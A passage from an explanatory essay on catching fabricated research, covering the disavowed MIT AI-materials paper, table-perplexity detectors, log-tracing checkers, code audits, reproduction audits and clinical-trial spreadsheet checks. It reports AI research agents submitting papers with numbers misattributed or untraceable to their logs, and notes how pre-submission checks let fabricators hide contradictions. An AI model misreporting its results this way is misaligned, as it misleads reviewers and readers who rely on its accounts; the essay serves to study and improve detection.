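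Six months later MIT disavowed the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT kept the outcome of its inquiry confidential, so there is no official account of what was invented. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. But Corning and 3M, two of the few companies that could fit the description, said they had not run such an experiment or shared data with him.

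A consistency check would have found errors in this paper. One appendix table reports an effect of 0.195 with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.105, and marks the effect as significant at the 1% level. The effect is only 1.86 times its standard error, which normally gives a p-value of about .06. Other appendix tables contain similar mismatches. An AI reviewer should have reported them, but honest papers contain such errors too. The obvious response would have been to correct the significance marks, which would have made the paper look better.

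A reader could also have doubted the paper because it was implausible. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science, lists several warning signs:

- **The company.** Very few US companies employ more than a thousand people to discover materials, and the paper spread them across very different fields, with 32% working on metals and alloys. The post names four candidates, none of which fits well.
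- **The results.** Nearly every analysis gave a clear answer. Even a round of layoffs supported the argument, because the firm mostly dismissed scientists with weak judgement.
- **The measurements.** The paper reduced the similarity of crystal structures to one score that supposedly worked for all kinds of materials, which would be extremely difficult. The distribution of the scores closely resembled one from a paper about drugs.

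A reader without special knowledge could notice only the neatness of the results, and a neat result can be true. The writer also admits to having the advantage of hindsight. Still, these objections are much more specific to this paper than the wrong significance marks are. An AI reviewer that knows both economics and materials science might have raised them earlier than the economists reading the preprint, but nobody seems to have tested this.

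The case against the paper became strong only when facts from outside it emerged. In January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper's integrity. He thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date, and wondered why a company would keep such a valuable system secret. Later that month Corning filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com. The World Intellectual Property Organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address.

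Dugan and Lahart also compared two early drafts. The scientists worked in 421 teams in the April 2024 draft and 221 in the September one. The share of ideas that came from AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. These contradictions may have innocent explanations, since 421 and 221 differ by a single digit and estimates can change as an analysis develops. A reviewer with only the final version couldn't have asked about them, because each draft could be consistent on its own.

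### Careless and careful fabricators

Consistency checks remain useful because people who invent results are often careless. Someone who makes up numbers one at a time has to keep every total, percentage and p-value consistent by hand, which is a lot of work in a paper with a hundred claims. The significance marks in the MIT paper may be an example of this carelessness. Most of the trial reports in Cole and colleagues' study that were retracted for misconduct also contained contradictions, but careful fabricators are probably rare among those caught.

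Authors can also run the same checks before they submit, which is the bigger problem for the future. Bianchi and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers this way, and the ICML conference has offered authors a tool for it. The writing agent in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* revises its text in three rounds and compares it with the experimental results in each round.

*VeriLoop* (2026) describes a research system that inserts numbers from its log files directly into the paper's text and tables, which prevents copying errors. The system also searches the code for hard-coded results and mock data. Inserting numbers automatically is a good way to keep a paper accurate when its results are real, but it would make a paper agree just as well with an invented log. Protection against fabrication therefore depends on the checks of the code and the log.

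An honest author who finds two contradictory numbers looks up the correct one, whereas a fabricator has nothing to look up and picks one of the two. The corrected sentence looks the same either way, and the reviewer no longer sees the contradiction that might have exposed the fabrication.

How much this weakens the reviewer's check depends on who runs it beforehand. Take the hypothetical common contradiction that occurs in 60% of fabricated papers and 30% of honest ones, and suppose that authors have a tool that finds 80% of such contradictions and that they fix whatever it finds:

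| Who checks before submission | Fabricated papers with a contradiction left | Honest papers with a contradiction left | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Only honest authors | 60% | 6% | 10 |
| Everybody | 12% | 6% | 2 |
| Only fabricators | 12% | 30% | 0.4 |

If only honest authors check their papers for contradictions, any that remain are much stronger evidence of fabrication than they are now. If all authors check, a contradiction is as strong a piece of evidence as it is now, but the reviewer can expose at most 12% of the fabricated papers instead of 60%. If only fabricators check, which is unlikely, a contradiction would even be a sign of honesty.

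The reviewer may not find all of that 12% either. If it uses the same model as the authors, the contradictions that remain are those the model tends to miss. In the extreme case where the model gives the same answer every time, the reviewer finds none of them. A different model, or several, would find more of them.

Peer review gives authors another chance to remove contradictions, because reviewers tell them what to fix. An editor should therefore keep the first submitted version and a record of the contradictions found in it, and ask for the data behind each correction that affects a main result.

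## What to check when a paper agrees with itself

The corrected example paper contains no contradictions, so a reviewer needs other evidence to find out whether anyone ran the experiment. A little of that evidence is in the paper, and the rest is in the authors' result files, code and raw data. Each of these usually takes more work to obtain and check than the one before.

### With the paper alone: layouts and numbers

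A language model can measure how predictable a text is. The measure, called perplexity, is low if the model could have guessed most of the text and high if its guesses are usually wrong. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, use perplexity to look for tables whose numbers an AI made up. They reason that an AI can easily imitate the layout of a results table, with the usual methods, data sets and column headings, but has more trouble imitating the uneven gains and odd decimals of real measurements. Their method works as follows:

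1. Make two copies of the table. In one, a placeholder replaces every number, so that only the layout remains. The other contains only the digits.
2. Have a small language model, such as GPT-2 from 2019, compute the perplexity of each copy.
3. Calculate the mismatch between them. If *d* is the perplexity of the digits minus the perplexity of the layout, the mismatch is sign(*d*) × log(1 + |*d*|). A high value means unusual numbers in an ordinary layout.
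4. Add simple statistics that need no language model, such as how often values repeat and how neatly the columns rise or fall. Invented tables tend to be too tidy.
5. Take the median of each measure over all the paper's tables, and let a classifier turn these medians into one score.

The new method's row in Table 2 of the example paper would appear as "new method" and a placeholder in the layout copy, and as "7 1 . 8" in the digit copy.

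The classifier was trained on part of a collection of 1,012 recent language-processing papers by human authors and 976 that GPT-4o wrote without running any experiments. GPT-4o was given abstracts of real papers on related topics, so the subjects were similar. The invented tables were convincing enough that three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables, half of them invented, did only moderately better than guessing.

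Huang and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random fabricated paper above a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. They tested the classifier on papers from the same collection that it hadn't seen, and on a separate set of 197 papers by the newer GPT-5.2 and 203 by people. For the share of papers flagged, they set a threshold meant to flag 5% of real papers. The last row below adds a calculation that assumes, as before, that 2% of all papers are fabricated:

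| | GPT-4o (familiar) | GPT-5.2 (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.987 | 0.883 |
| Fabricated papers flagged | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Real papers flagged | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Probability that a flagged paper is fabricated | 26% | 8% |

The classifier's AUROC of 0.883 averages over all possible thresholds, but an editor has to choose one that flags few honest authors. At that threshold, the classifier missed nearly four in five of the GPT-5.2 papers. Papers by models from late 2026 may be even harder to detect.

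Even a very high score is weaker evidence than a contradiction, which gives the reviewer two statements to quote and a question for the authors. A high score means only that the tables resemble those GPT-4o invented. Every number in them could still be true, so the authors would have nothing specific to answer.

It is also unclear what the classifier detects. The main comparison pits AI-written papers with invented results against human-written papers with presumably real ones. There is no group of AI-written papers about real experiments, so part of the score may reflect whether an AI or a human laid out the table and chose the number of decimals. There is also no group of human-written papers with invented results. If the example paper's authors invented 1,250 right and wrong answers and calculated the averages from them, their table might well look as irregular as a real one.

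The method is also weak on partly fabricated papers, because one invented ablation among several real tables has little effect on the median. Huang and colleagues describe TAB-AUDIT as a way to choose papers for manual review, not as standalone evidence of fabrication. It is practical for that because it needs only the tables and a small model. An editor could use a high score to decide whose files to request first, but shouldn't cite it in a letter as a reason for suspicion.

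### What the result files of AI agents contain

Result files are the tables and logs that a program writes while it runs. They let a reviewer check a number's provenance, meaning the record of which run, file or measurement produced it. For the example paper, they could be as small as ten lists of right and wrong answers, one for each run of the two systems.

Journals rarely have such files for papers by human authors, so the best evidence comes from AI agents. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions an acceptable follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems. For each problem, they received the original paper with its code and data, and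 had to submit a new paper with their own code and logs. They knew the rules in advance, including that every number must be traceable to a log.

Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 problems, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. The news report about integrity defects in AI-written papers is based on the other 114 submissions.

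A submission fails if it misses a single integrity criterion, so the 114 that failed were not all fabricated. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 52% of checks comparing the paper's description with the code failed, as did 38% of checks that numbers were properly traceable and only 1% of checks for hard-coded results. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. If the paper repeated the wrong number consistently, nobody could have noticed either error from the paper alone.

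The pass rate of 21 out of 135 also depends partly on how strict the judge was. GPT-6-Astra graded all the submissions, including its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, it passed 12, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism towards its own company's models probably doesn't explain why GPT-6-Astra ranked them first.

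### Tracing a number to its run

The obvious way to use result files is to search them for the reported number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues show that this hardly works, and in October 2026 they published a program that does more. It is a claim-to-evidence checker with fixed rules and no language model:

1. **Collecting claims.** The program lists the paper's numbers that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It stores each one with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
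2. **Value match.** It searches the machine-written result files for values that round to the reported number. A percentage may also appear as a fraction, so 0.718 matches 71.8%. The agent's notes, code and draft text don't count, because a number there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. **Context score.** It compares the words around the claim with the labels of each matching entry.
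4. **Decoy values.** It repeats the search and scoring with ten slightly different numbers. For 71.8 these run from 70.8 to 72.8 in steps of 0.2, leaving out 71.8 itself.
5. **Verdict.** A claim is "certified" if its best context score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of every decoy. It is "unattributed" if the value occurs in the files but fails one of these tests, and "untraced" if there is no usable match.

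The context score is:

score = shared words / √(words in either × words around the claim)

Suppose the words around the 71.8 in the example paper are "new", "method", "accuracy", "test" and "questions", and an entry in the result file has the label "new method accuracy mean". They share three words, and there are six different words in total:

3 / √(6 × 5) = 0.55

If the only matching entry had the label "baseline accuracy mean", the score would be:

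1 / √(7 × 5) = 0.17

This still exceeds 0.12. If no decoy scored as high, the checker would accept a number that belongs to the baseline. One shared word can be enough when the context is short.

The decoys protect against coincidental matches. A large result file may contain so many similar numbers with similar labels that almost any value would match one of them well. In that case the decoys score as high as the claim, and the match is weak evidence.

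Two claims from agents' papers show how the steps work together. One paper gives an entropy, a measure of disorder, as 0.8749 bits. The files contain two matching values. The better match, 0.87487, is labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scores 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the claim. The other claim is 0.1000, which occurs 24 times in an agent's files but never as the result the paper describes. Its best match, a configuration setting, scores 0.11, so the claim stays unattributed, though a score of 0.12 would have passed the threshold.

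### What the checker can and cannot settle

The human annotators labelled 256 numbers, 45 of which were settings or extraction errors. The checker certified 85 of the other 211, and the annotators judged 78 of those 85 traceable, a precision of 92%. With a sample this small, the true precision could plausibly lie between 84% and 97%.

The annotators found no proper support for 53 numbers. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files as values for something else, and the other 6 didn't appear at all. Adjusting for how the team chose the sample lowers the share found in the files to 81%. Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, gave the baseline's result for the new method, or presented one seed's result as an average. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, but the only match in the files was a log entry for a step that took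 1.57 seconds.

A simple search for the value found a match for 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, and for 88% of a separate set of decoys constructed to be wrong.

That 88% suggests that the 81% estimate for misattribution may be too high. If most wrong numbers match something in the files by chance, the annotators could find an invented number "elsewhere" too. The decoys lie close to reported values, though, so a freely invented number may match less often. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think coincidences were rare among the labelled claims. A standard deviation in place of a mean does look like a mix-up, but the 1.57 seconds looks more like a coincidence. Misattribution is probably still more common than invention in these papers. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented, since some came from earlier literature and others may be calculations that the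 agent never saved.

A failure to certify a number means very little, and a reviewer who treated uncertified numbers as false would be wrong more often than right. Of the 126 genuine claims that the checker didn't certify, the annotators judged 80 (63%) traceable. Often the right entry had a vague label, or a sentence contained so many numbers that the relevant words were a small part of its context.

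Claude Opus 5.5, given the same passages and candidate entries as the annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. On the 129 claims not used to tune the methods, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. The sensible arrangement is to let the checker approve what it can, use a language model to sort the rest, and have a person review whatever remains doubtful.

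Checking only a paper's main results can make it look better than it is. Claude Opus 5.5's papers did well with the official judge, which examined only two or three numerical points per submission. But the checker certified just 14% of their numbers, compared with 76% of those in GPT-6-Astra's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the headline numbers were right and many of the others were poorly documented, but they haven't confirmed this.

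The checker takes almost no effort to run once the files are available. It needs papers in LaTeX and results in a readable format, and it can fail on very large files. The search ran out of time on 15 submissions.

The more serious limit is that a log can be false. If a script randomly marked each of the example paper's answers correct with 72% probability and saved the average under "new method accuracy", the checker would accept the 71.8%. The reviewer needs the code to discover this.

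### Reading the code

Reading the code can show whether a program runs the experiment that the paper describes, as FabScore does for papers written by AI. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* presents AuditOwl, a similar tool for papers by human authors. AuditOwl compares a paper's claims with its code, then tries to refute its own findings. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues applied it to 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025.

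AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of the papers. It reported 609 discrepancies in them, with a median of 7 per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. These percentages measure precision, so they don't show how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed.

AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced in only 8 of the 100 papers. Many of the other discrepancies were differences between the method in the paper and the one in the code. If a typical paper at a leading conference has seven discrepancies, finding a few is no reason to suspect fabrication. A reviewer should instead look for a typed-in score, mock data where the paper describes real data, a table that no script could have produced, or similar problems.

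### Running the experiments again

Rerunning the code tests whether it produces the reported numbers. A rerun can catch values that authors changed afterward and results that the program can't produce. But someone should read the code first, because a rerun also reproduces hard-coded results.

In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. According to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), the auditors downloaded code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper's claims. They completed 105 full reproductions. They reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only 8.

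*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) also gives the figures 34 and 8, but counts them among 92 papers with at least five testable claims. On either count, more than nine in ten papers fell short of the 80% mark.

程 stresses that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud. Code often lacked essential files or relied on software that had since changed. Four papers depended on AI models that their providers had withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another had a table on the reliability of an AI judge, but the published code contained neither the judge nor a script for the table. The release may be the wrong version or lack a file, so the reviewer should ask for the correct version or the missing file.

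The reasoning about contradictions applies here too. Suppose 92% of honest papers miss the 80% mark. Even if every fabricated paper missed it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.92, or 1.09, so missing the mark would raise the probability of fabrication from 2% to 2.2%.

Sometimes the rerun itself is at fault. The AI company Hugging Face organised a public challenge to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with coding agents. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. At least one claim was marked falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. But independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so the outcome depended partly on who ran the reproduction.

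Money may be one reason. The median cost of a full reproduction in the SAI audit was about $8,900, and the cost exceeded $100,000 for 17 papers. The challenge's organisers offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). A team with $20 has to shrink most experiments, and a smaller experiment can give a different result even if nobody made a mistake.

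Results are also hard to reproduce in psychology, where analyses usually need little computing. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) summarise attempts by 67 teams to reproduce 64 articles from a leading journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final data sets. For the same articles, the rate was only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The teams often couldn't reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded participants and calculated variables, so a paper can fail to reproduce from raw data simply because nobody wrote those steps down.

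Rerunning the example paper's experiment would take relatively little compute, with two systems, five runs and 250 questions. An average of 71.2% with new seeds would be unremarkable. If the new method did not beat the baseline in any run, the reviewer should ask for the original answers before drawing a conclusion, since a changed model or a missing setting could explain the result.

### Raw data from clinical trials

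In research with people, the raw data are often a spreadsheet with one row per participant. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, describes what such spreadsheets revealed at one journal. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor there, examined all 526 randomised trials that *Anaesthesia* received between February 2017 and March 2020. The "false" data included duplicated data, impossible values and wrong calculations, whatever the cause. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if the false data seemed bad enough to invalidate it:

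| | Trials | With false data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient spreadsheet | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient spreadsheet | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

For trials without a spreadsheet, Carlisle could still use the manuscript, the trial's registered plan and the authors' other papers. Carlisle's article also has inconsistencies. It gives the number of trials with false data as 73 in most places but 74 in one, and the number of zombies as 43 but once as 44. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion.

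*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites Carlisle's 26% as the share of trials with fabricated data. That is too strong, because the 26% counts trials Carlisle called "zombies", which also include trials ruined by incompetence.

Carlisle coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value to make repetitions visible, searched for repeated sequences, and recalculated the reported averages and tests. One trial that the journal had already published had a spreadsheet with 536 rows and 91 columns, and Carlisle found copied blocks in it only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. In three other trials by one team, some of the patients were the same people with a different age, height or weight. Carlisle noticed this only after looking at all three spreadsheets together.

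None of this has to leave a trace in a manuscript. The three zombies without spreadsheets were exceptions. One had 21 wrong p-values out of 23, which a program like statcheck might catch, and another contained data and graphs from an earlier paper. In the third, 32 different counts of patients were all even, such as 26 of 100 and 66 of 100. These counts don't contradict one another, but if they were independent, the chance that all 32 would be even is 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion. Somebody may have copied the data of 50 patients to make 100, which would double every count.

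Carlisle also tested whether the groups in each trial were suspiciously similar or different at the start, which requires only the manuscript. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 showed nothing unusual on this test, so a journal that asked for spreadsheets only after a suspicious result would miss most of them.

### How the journal chose trials for closer scrutiny

The 153 trials weren't a random sample, so the 44% isn't an estimate of how common false data are in trials generally. Until March 2019 the journal asked for a spreadsheet only if something had raised suspicion, such as copied text, implausible results or earlier false data from the same authors. It obtained spreadsheets for 16 of 314 trials in this period. After that it routinely asked authors from seven countries that submitted many papers, and obtained spreadsheets for 137 of 212 trials.

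Suspicion alone can't explain the high figure. Eight of the first 16 spreadsheets contained false data, but without those 16 trials the rate is almost the same, at 59 of 137, or 43%. The choice of countries and Carlisle's expectations could still have affected it. Carlisle knew who had submitted each trial and was readier to call a trial a zombie if its authors had submitted one before. The article itself raises the possibility that bias inflated the differences between countries. The 2% is no more reliable, because the other 373 trials may contain false data that nobody could see.

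A fairer comparison uses every trial in each period, with or without a spreadsheet, so it doesn't depend on which trials within a period received closer scrutiny. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before the policy changed and in 61 of 212 (29%) afterwards. The comparison assumes that the submissions were similar in both periods and that Carlisle's standards stayed the same. Even if practice or greater suspicion caused part of the increase, a sevenfold rise is hard to explain without the spreadsheets.

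*Anaesthesia* later stopped selecting trials by country. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes nine months from June 2023 in which an editor asked for anonymised patient data and code for every randomised trial that the journal sent to reviewers. The request should come before publication, since Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, notes that patient data are often unavailable afterwards. Bramley found that problematic trials were all single-centre and tended to have fewer authors, but otherwise couldn't reliably tell them from other trials without the data.

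A typical spreadsheet in Carlisle's audit had about 4,600 cells, so checking one takes time, and a careful reader can still miss things. In one trial, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. More careful fabricators could avoid such repeats, and Mo and colleagues point out that fabricated patient data can be statistically plausible. If a trial involves several hospitals, software can compare their data and pick out an unusual hospital, but this isn't possible in a single-centre trial.

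Well-simulated raw data can pass consistency checks, so the reviewer has to look for records that the authors don't control. A hospital can say whether it treated the patients, and a company can say whether it supplied the data. In the MIT case, Corning and 3M were able to deny supplying it. An AI reviewer can identify which record would settle the question, but an editor or institution usually has to request it.

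The table below lists the minimum access a reviewer needs to detect each kind of false result. The last column gives reasons the check can still fail with that access.

| False result | Least access needed | What to look for | How it can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented numbers that conflict or are impossible | Paper | Contradictions and failed recalculations | The authors correct the numbers before submitting |
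| Invented numbers or experiments with no run behind them | Result files (TAB-AUDIT may raise a suspicion from the paper) | A missing log or result | The number occurs in the files by coincidence |
| A real number from the wrong run (misattributed, not fabricated) | Result files | An entry whose label doesn't fit the claim | The labels are vague |
| Preset or simulated output | Code | Typed-in scores, mock data or a missing experiment | The authors leave out the relevant code |
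| Copied or altered participants | Raw data | Repeated sequences and near-identical rows | The copies are in another trial's spreadsheet |
| Carefully simulated raw data | Records that the authors don't control | Confirmation from the hospital, company or laboratory | The records are confidential or no longer exist |
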